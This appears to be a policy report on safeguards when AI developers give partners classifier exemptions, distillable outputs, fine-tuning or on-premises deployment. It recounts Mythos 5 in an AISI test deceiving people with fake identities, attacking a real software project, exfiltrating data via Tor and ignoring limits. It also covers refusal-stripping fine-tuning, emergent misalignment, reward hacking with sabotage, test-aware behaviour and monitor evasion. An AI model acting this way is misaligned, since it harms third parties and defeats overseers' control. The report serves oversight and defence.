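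The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. XenoSpectrum reported that Mythos 5 continued its campaign against the project until it reached its token limit and the run ended.

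AISI had set a legitimate task and did not misuse the model. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone or attack a real project. AISI accepts part of the blame because its design choices made the behaviour possible. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, but the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the test "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

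Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, found that in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). In the eight runs besides the main one, Mythos 5 also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account. Neither organisation found any resulting harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed this case and three earlier ones partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

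AISI's researchers then tested how easily someone could have stopped the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before the malicious submission, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access. They made as many as 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. With all 16 edits, the model still continued the attack in every sample, even though, when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

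A partner therefore cannot rely on written limits to replace a safeguard the developer has turned off. The test was a little unfair to the model because it put the limits in a summary of past work, when they would normally come in the instructions, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this. Even so, failing to follow a direct order three times in 25 is a poor result. A block on outside connections would have worked regardless of how the model reasoned, and AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations.

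It is harder to say how much the missing classifiers mattered. They are meant to block this kind of activity and are trained to recognise malicious code, but AISI also kept them off in its follow-up experiments, so the results do not show how many attacks they would have stopped. There is also some reason to doubt monitoring in general. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads records after the event, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

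The danger of an exemption also varies with the model. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic thinks better training may explain the improvement in its newer models. AISI is less sure, because those models may have behaved well only because they were being tested. They raised that possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

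AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A developer could make the same mistake by carrying a partner's exemption over to each new release. The exemption needs a new decision for each model, even if nothing about the partner has changed.

Anthropic seems to have had little chance to notice the July attack as it happened. The two organisations had to agree terms under which a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records, which suggests that Anthropic could not use them freely. It had more information in four separate incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by another partner. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, where they broke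 into other organisations' systems.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 records. That search missed a batch of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic already had the evidence but had not looked at it. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, the January records would have been deleted long before August.

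Because the attack had failed, AISI and GitHub were able to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. If the maintainer had accepted the code, other people might have installed it, and ending AISI's access would not have removed it from their computers. AISI called the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

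A rogue employee with the same exemption could have launched the same attack by giving the model this goal, and could have hidden the evidence better than Mythos 5 did. The case therefore gives a rough idea of how much someone could attempt through an exempt account in three days if the partner's monitoring were as limited as AISI's.

AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its tests, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It has also searched about 40,000 old records for similar behaviour. For its September test of GPT-6 Astra, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned the classifiers off again but had another AI system simulate everything the model could reach, so no action touched a real system. This is much safer but less realistic. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results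 it was seeing were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had believed they were real. Simulation also suits only evaluators, because a company using a model to defend its own network has to let it work on real systems.

### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. A company that wants to copy a skill, such as fixing bugs, writes many prompts covering it, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out the bad answers, for example code that fails its tests, and trains the student, often an open-weight model, on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

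The training works on one fragment of text at a time. Suppose the prompt is x and the teacher's answer consists of the fragments y₁, y₂, … yₙ. The student assigns a probability to each fragment, given the prompt and the fragments before it. Training changes the student's weights to increase the sum

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

so that the teacher's answer becomes more likely as a whole. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts in the teacher's manner. The copier never needs the teacher's weights. An API that also revealed the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible fragments would teach the student more per answer, which is one reason for a developer to return only text.

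A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which then serve as rewards in further training. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since it introduced o1 in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models, and that it suspected DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models. Later that year, in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but denied adding them deliberately. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from what the two companies have published.

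Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on valuable skills such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and some had Claude grade answers.

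The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which showed similar requests, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

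Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the case to argue for controls on chip exports to China, so it had reasons to present the campaigns as serious. Its figures also measure how much text the accounts collected, not how much the resulting models improved.

The best measurements of how much a model gains from training on another model's outputs come from experiments where the researchers knew exactly what the training data was. In one, published with R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions it had generated while developing R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. R1, which is about 20 times larger, solved 79.8%. The same 32-billion-weight base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial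 and error instead, without R1's solutions.

Copying can take far less data than that. In the 2025 paper *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 solutions with reasoning from a Google Gemini model and trained a student on the best 1,000. The student's score on the same competition rose from about 27% to 50%. It had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it to use that knowledge by reasoning for longer.

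Copying a model by training on its answers works less well when the student model lacks the underlying knowledge. In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer tests showed that the students had picked up ChatGPT's style and little of its factual accuracy. They improved mainly on tasks that the training examples covered well. All the students were weaker than today's open-weight models, so the limits may be different now.

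None of these experiments tested the ability that makes Mythos dangerous, which is finding and exploiting flaws in large programs over long series of actions. Someone copying the model can check exploits automatically, since each one either runs or fails, and can easily keep only the ones that work. But a single attempt may involve hundreds of steps, and the student model has to recover from its own mistakes. Copying therefore seems likely to reproduce part of this ability, but much less likely to reproduce all of it.

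Open-weight models are catching up with closed models in cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Distillation may have contributed, but so could better training methods and more computing power, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

A partner that used a restricted model's answers to train a copy of it would be more dangerous than a stranger doing the same through thousands of fake accounts. The partner is already allowed to send large numbers of requests on exactly the subjects the developer wants to protect, and 59,000 answers could go unnoticed in a month of ordinary work. Some partners also see more than customers do. AISI, for example, had access to the full reasoning of every model in its investigation, and that reasoning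 is excellent material for training a copy.

The developer's best chance of noticing misuse comes from the content of the requests. A company securing its own software asks about that software, while someone copying the model's answers needs varied examples and may send the same kind of task many times. However, someone has to keep and compare records of the requests, and under some arrangements the customer or a cloud provider does this. A rogue employee who copies answers slowly over a year would be hard to spot under any arrangement.

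A developer can stop a copier from collecting new answers by closing the account, but the copier keeps the student model. Distillation differs in this way from other misuse through an API. A stolen exploit becomes less useful over time, but the copier can keep using a student model to look for new flaws. The student runs without the developer's classifiers or logs, and the copier can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training examples. If the copier publishes the student's weights, no one can withdraw them.

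## What changes when a partner can fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning access lets a partner change the developer's own model, so an outsider can influence how it behaves. Someone who distills a model instead trains a copy on their own computers.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

Suppose a bank has millions of lines of code in a programming language it invented. The model has never seen this language, so the bank wants to train it on old code reviews. The bank uploads a file of examples to the model's developer. Each example contains a prompt (a piece of code) and the answer the bank wants (the review an engineer wrote).

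The developer screens the partner's training file before using it. For example, *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's service rejected datasets with too many examples that broke its usage policies. If the file passes, the developer runs the training on its own computers. Changing every weight of a large model for each customer would be expensive, so services often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

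A common kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Say W is one of the model's tables of weights, with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. The service trains two much thinner tables, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, and the tuned model uses

W + BA

in place of W. The original table holds 64 million numbers, while B and A together hold 256,000, or 0.4% as many. The developer can add the bank's adapter for the bank's requests only, and can delete it without touching the original model.

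Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that runs automatically when the training job ends. A test of code reviews would show whether the bank's reviews had improved, but not whether the model still refuses to write ransomware, so the developer needs a separate safety test. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft already evaluate tuned models. After testing, the bank sends requests to its tuned model through the API as before.

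The bank could also train the model on rewards instead of example answers. Training on examples uses the same calculation as distillation, with the bank's answers in place of a teacher's. For training on rewards, the bank uploads prompts and a reward function, which is a program or another model that scores answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the loop: the model writes answers, the reward function scores each one, and the service adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the training tries to increase

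J = E[R(x, y)]

which is the average reward over the bank's prompts and the model's own answers. The bank might give 1 point for a bug fix that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails.

Fine-tuning with rewards is harder for the developer to screen. The uploaded file may contain no answers, so the developer has to work out what behaviour the scoring rule will encourage. The developer should also check what the model writes during training.

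### Why fine-tuning differs from prompting

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce a model's refusals, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation and leaves the refusal training intact. The developer cannot lock those weights separately, because the model uses the same ones for everything else. The change also carries over to every later conversation, so a partner no longer has to disguise harmful requests in ways a classifier might notice.

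Two studies from 2025 show limits to how far a developer can rely on screening and refusals. Davies and colleagues found that checking training examples or later requests one at a time is not enough, because each can be harmless by itself. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues found that tuned versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost their refusals. At the time, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, which hosted the Claude model, screened training data for harmful content, while Google's Vertex AI did not. Murphy and colleagues scored whether answers were direct and specific, not whether they were correct, so their result is stronger evidence of the models' willingness to help than of how useful the help would be.

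A developer should therefore plan for a tuned model that refuses nothing. The developer still has the original weights, the uploaded data and the tuned version, so it can compare the model before and after training and re-examine the evidence if something goes wrong later. Its classifiers and logging keep running, and it can delete the tuned version without ending the partner's ordinary API access. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, uploaded training material counts as the customer's content, so a developer that relies on auditing this data should agree with the partner beforehand on who may read it and for how long.

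Fine-tuning also means that a rogue employee could change the model all their colleagues use by slipping a few examples into the company's dataset. An intruder with a stolen login could do the same if the login allows fine-tuning. Most of a partner's staff only need to ask the model questions, so the developer can limit fine-tuning to a few accounts.

### Auditing the data and the finished model

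An audit can look for patterns across the whole dataset and then test the tuned model for them. Egler and colleagues assigned this to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read training examples, get a summary of the full dataset, question the original and tuned models side by side, and run small programs. It could also give the tuned model 330 harmful prompts, either as written or adapted to patterns in the training data. It then gave the tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

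The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, auditing each 20 times. OpenAI's existing defences had missed all eight harmful ones. The developer rejects any model that scores above a chosen cut-off, and lowering the cut-off causes more false alarms. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that scored above the cut-off at three false-alarm rates.

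| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Harmful prompts as written | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples, questions and adapted prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus the dataset summary and small programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

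Questioning the models was almost useless by itself, because the agent did not know what to ask. With the training data, it knew where to look. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning always has this data, while someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from the internet usually does not.

The best result, 56.2%, is less reliable than it looks. The five harmless models received 100 audits in total, so a 1% false-alarm rate means just one false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the full set of tools caught only 6.2%, while a smaller set did far better. One high score for a harmless model seems to account for most of that drop. Some false alarms may also have been partly right, since harmless training can accidentally weaken a model's safety.

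Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce many false flags on a public service. If one tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A developer with 50 vetted partners would have far fewer jobs, and its staff could investigate every flag.

Auditors can run into other developers' safeguards, or their own. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the stronger Claude Opus 4 refused to work with some of the dangerous material. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better if its developer lets it read the material it is auditing.

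The developer can also inspect the tuned model's weights for traces of harmful training. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores the weight changes in LoRA adapters. When harmful examples made up 5% of the training data, the score separated harmful from harmless adapters with an AUROC of 0.995, averaged over four base models. With 10% harmful examples, the AUROC was 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

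With all its tools, the auditing agent reached a lower AUROC of 0.811. But Egler and colleagues chose attacks that are especially hard to detect, so the two figures do not show that reading weights works better than questioning models. AUROC also summarizes performance across every possible cut-off, while a developer needs to know how many harmful models it would catch at the cut-off it uses.

Inspecting the model's internals is most useful when its answers look normal. According to *CANARY* (2026), tests of a model's answers can miss harmful training when only 1% to 5% of the examples are harmful, even though the model's internal activity has already changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) covers backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. One of its methods uses the weight changes to rank every text fragment in the model's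 vocabulary by how strongly the tuned model has learned to respond to it. The ranking could point an auditor to the trigger without guesswork.

These comparisons should use the original model as the baseline. If the developer compared each version only with the one before, a partner could change the model substantially in steps that each looked small. Google, for example, lets customers start a new tuning job from a model they have already tuned.

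### Adding safety examples to the training

The developer can mix its own examples into the partner's data, pairing harmful requests with refusals, so that fine-tuning also trains the model to refuse such requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* while training open-weight models to follow instructions. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. When too many were added, the models began to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

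Nobody in that study was trying to remove the refusals, but *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence against deliberately harmful training data. The defence creates a backdoor by adding a secret phrase to as few as 11 safety examples used in fine-tuning. The developer then adds the same phrase to every user request, which brings the refusals back. In their tests, the tuned models were about as safe as the originals and still did well on the new task. The defence depends on the partner not knowing the phrase and on the developer running the model, so it would not work if the weights were transferred to the partner.

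*Antibody* (2026) proposes another defence that requires control of the training. The developer reduces how much harmful examples affect the weights, and can also limit how long the training runs. People who hold the weights have no such limit. In all 72 runs in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), further harmful training made models with built-in defences more harmful than they were at release.

None of these defences is enough alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested combinations of attacks and defences and found that a defence for one stage of the process rarely works against attacks at another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model. A developer would therefore have to retest its defences on each new model it opens to tuning.

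### Classifiers on tuned models

After fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, the developer's classifiers can still block harmful answers. They may work less well than before, because a tuned model can write in ways that the classifiers' training did not cover.

Davies and colleagues built and tested two monitors based on OpenAI's o1-mini. One flagged answers that broke OpenAI's rules, and the other flagged exchanges that seemed suspicious. Used together on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, they blocked between 66% and 77% of the test questions under two older attacks, but few under the researchers' new attacks. The monitors evaluated each exchange separately. A system that compares many exchanges might do better. The study mostly left that question open, but the researchers expected such comparisons to be difficult in large datasets full of ordinary requests.

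These results are a reason not to give one partner both fine-tuning access and an exemption from the classifiers. An evaluator or security firm may have good reasons to want either. But if a partner had both, the model might refuse nothing and no classifier would block its answers. The developer would then have to rely on logs, the contract and any controls the partner runs. If a partner needs both, it would be safer to keep the tuned model in an isolated test environment.

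### When harmless training goes wrong

Partners can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in newer open-weight models. The training probably teaches the model to answer whatever it is asked, which makes it less likely to refuse.

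Fine-tuning a model on flawed data for one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On subjects unrelated to code, the tuned model's answers then included dangerous advice, attempts to deceive users and claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions showed harmful aims or attitudes, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

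A model trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples requested the code for a computer security class. One explanation is that unexplained sabotage teaches the model to act like a malicious character, while a legitimate request does not. A security firm that trains a model on vulnerable code should therefore make the reason clear in its examples.

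*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) later showed that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme sports tips also causes emergent misalignment. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to cause the effect, so limiting adapter size does not prevent it.

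The damage seems fairly easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI researchers found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They also found patterns of internal activity linked to the misaligned behaviour, including one that resembled a "toxic persona". These patterns could serve as a warning sign after a tuning job.

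Flawed rewards can cause similar problems. Anthropic researchers taught a model about possible ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and to cooperate with malicious users, and in 12% of the relevant tests it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The bank's model would likewise earn full rewards if it learned to alter the tests instead of fixing the bugs. The bank might see only that its scores had improved, so the developer's safety test should cover far more than the task the bank trained for.

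### Which models outsiders can tune

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not seem to offer public fine-tuning of their strongest models. Their fine-tuning services have changed considerably since the 2025 attacks, but the companies do not link the changes to misuse in their published notices.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in the schedule. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so any harmful one that an earlier check missed could stay in use for some time.

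The remaining customers can tune only older models. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, listed GPT-4.1 variants for training on examples and o4-mini for training on rewards, though OpenAI had already announced in April that it would shut down tuned o4-mini models in October. In May 2026, Microsoft listed reward-based tuning of a newer model, GPT-5, as generally available but "gated", which suggests that customers need approval. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is well behind OpenAI's current models.

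Anthropic has offered much less fine-tuning access. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models, and the service covered Anthropic's smallest model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a single US region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS moved the model to legacy status in that region on 10 March 2026, which ended new tuning jobs, and retired it there on 10 September. Anthropic's terms still say it may offer fine-tuning, so private arrangements are possible.

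Google, by contrast, has expanded fine-tuning. In April 2026, a customer complained in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that no Gemini 3 model could be tuned. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, training on examples was generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash by 20 November, while training on rewards covers the older Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. The November entries for the stronger Gemini 4 models list many features, but not fine-tuning.

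Some partners want fine-tuning mainly to get fewer refusals, and a developer can meet that need more safely by offering them a more permissive version of the model. Google Cloud, for example, offers approved customers a more permissive version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive cybersecurity. Google can test this one version thoroughly and give it to all approved customers, which is much less work than auditing a different model for each partner.

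A permissive version of the model would be no better at the bank's private programming language. The bank could put the language's manual in the prompt, since Gemini 4 models accept about a million tokens. If that isn't good enough, the bank can tune an open-weight model on its own computers, but then no frontier developer screens the data, audits the result or can delete it.

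## What changes when the model runs inside the partner's systems

Some partners cannot send their data to a developer, so they ask for the model to run inside their own systems. In such an on-premises deployment, classifiers, logs and account checks work only if someone installs and runs them, and that person may report to the partner.

### From a private cloud to an air gap

In a private cloud, the developer or its cloud provider runs the model on machines reserved for one partner. This is still API access, with more isolation, so the developer can replace a classifier the same day or refuse the next request. The main change is usually who can read the records, since the partner may hold the encryption keys to its own prompts and answers.

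A sealed system sits in the partner's building, but the partner's staff can only send it requests. The weights stay encrypted, and the hardware can check for tampering. The developer can install its classifiers on the same machines, and can send updates and receive short reports, such as a daily count of blocked requests, over a narrow connection. If the partner cuts that connection, the developer learns nothing more, and access ends only if the developer had already set the licence to expire.

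An air-gapped network has no outside connection, so the developer can't cut off access remotely. Someone has to carry each update in, usually after the partner has inspected it. A classifier can still block requests there, but it stays the same until the next delivery. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, it could apply the change to every user at once. An air-gapped partner would have kept the old classifier until the next delivery. If one of the partner's own employees had found the jailbreak, Anthropic might never have heard of it.

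Google has sold its Gemini models for air-gapped networks since August 2025, as part of a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's building with no connection to Google.

| Arrangement | Classifiers | Logs | Updates | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud run by the developer | Developer runs and changes them | Developer or partner keeps them; the developer's systems can scan them | Developer installs them when it likes | Developer, within hours |
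| Sealed system at the partner's site | Run on site; the developer can change them while the connection is open | Partner keeps them and decides what to send | Developer sends them; the partner lets them in | Partner, or a licence that expires |
| Air-gapped network | Run only if someone installed them, and stay the same until the next delivery | Never leave the network | Someone carries them in after the partner's tests | Partner, or a licence tied to a clock inside the system |

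"Cloud" and "air-gapped" can describe the same system. Cloud companies run isolated data centres for governments, as Amazon has done for US intelligence agencies since 2014. In these data centres, the cloud provider, rather than the model developer, can physically stop the machines, and the agency is the provider's customer. How much control the developer has kept depends on whose staff can log in and what they are allowed to do there.

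Isolation changes which kinds of misuse are likely. It greatly reduces the risk from an intruder with a stolen password, who can do little from outside an air-gapped network. But the risk from a rogue employee rises, because they can reword a forbidden request hundreds of times without the developer noticing the pattern. The partner's leaders can also decide to break the rules without anyone who would object finding out.

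### Claude Gov

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Department began using Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, in March 2025, accessing the models through other companies' platforms.

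A year later the two disagreed about the limits on Claude's use, and the Department excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The lawsuits that followed produced the most detailed public account of a frontier model running inside a partner's systems. Most of it appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The technical facts come from declarations by Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic wanted to show how little control it had. But they are probably right, because the Department had strong reason to dispute them and offered no evidence against them.

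Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to search a thousand intercepted messages for mentions of a shipment. A monitor gives the prompt a risk score and records it, but the monitor cannot intervene, so the model answers regardless of the score. Anthropic cannot see the prompt or the score. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, adds that the company cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes or other monitoring systems once the model is in use.

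The scores could still help the Department catch a rogue employee if someone there reads them and follows up, but they are no use to the developer. They also don't stop misuse as it happens, since a high score on a dangerous request would at best lead to an investigation after the analyst already had the answer.

The remaining safeguard is the model's training. Claude Gov has different guardrails from the commercial models, which may refuse to work with classified material. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this, and the district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode shows why a developer makes a separate model for such a partner. It also shows that training, the safeguard most certain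 to remain when a model moves into a partner's systems, is the most likely to interfere with the partner's work.

The last layer is the usage policy, which the Department's platform providers accepted. By January 2026 it had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

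Training works best on requests that are dangerous because of their subject, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It is less suited to preventing the Department's two forbidden uses, which depend on facts outside the conversation. A request to find patterns in a table of phone records looks the same whether the phones belong to Americans or to foreigners, and a request to classify an object in a photograph does not show whether a person will review the result before a weapon fires. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for intelligence work, and one that answers them cannot distinguish forbidden uses from permitted ones.

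Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or to a main contractor, and has no further role in putting it on the Department's systems. The deployed model's weights do not change, and Anthropic cannot update the model as a company would patch ordinary software. To change anything, it has to train a replacement. The cloud providers and the Department then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback.

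Anthropic also cannot switch the model off. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reported that the company told the appeals court this. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the break in February 2026, he gave the Department up to six months to phase Claude out. If the Department had used Claude during those months for something the policy forbade, Anthropic could not have detected it. If the company had found out some other way, it could have protested but not stopped it. With Fable 5, by contrast, the company cut off every user within hours of a government order.

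These facts matter more as the models get stronger. A partner that is allowed to use a model for offensive hacking, with no classifier able to block its requests, has roughly the access that the UK's AI Security Institute had in its July test, but without the open internet. The district court's order cites news reports from April 2026 that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, but doesn't describe how. If Mythos runs there the way Claude Gov ran at the Department, Anthropic has no record of the software flaws the agency's staff find with it, and could not warn the makers of the affected software if a list of those flaws leaked.

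### Limits that only a contract enforces

On a classified network, the developer has little chance of discovering a breach of contract. The court record describes one occasion when Anthropic seems to have asked about a particular use. According to Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supports the Department. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. A developer that depends on such conversations will hear about well-known operations but not secret ones.

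Exceptions are awkward too. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He described this as an approval role in military decisions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander will want to ignore a rule that requires a phone call in the middle of an operation, and the developer would not find out.

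If a developer learns of a breach, it can end the contract and refuse to supply the next version. That threat gives partners some reason to comply, because models become outdated quickly and a partner with last year's model falls behind. But the penalty takes effect slowly, and the partner keeps a working copy of a model that is still as dangerous as when it was delivered.

Governments can also resist a developer's restrictions in ways that companies cannot. Before the break, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. He never did, so no court has decided whether he could. A bank or a software firm has no such power and could expect to be sued if it broke its contract. A developer that sets contractual limits on a government relies largely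 on that government's own lawyers, inspectors and courts to enforce them.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also promised to enforce these limits not only through written terms.

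According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). OpenAI controls the safeguards, runs and updates the classifiers itself, and does not supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the Department, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks its terms.

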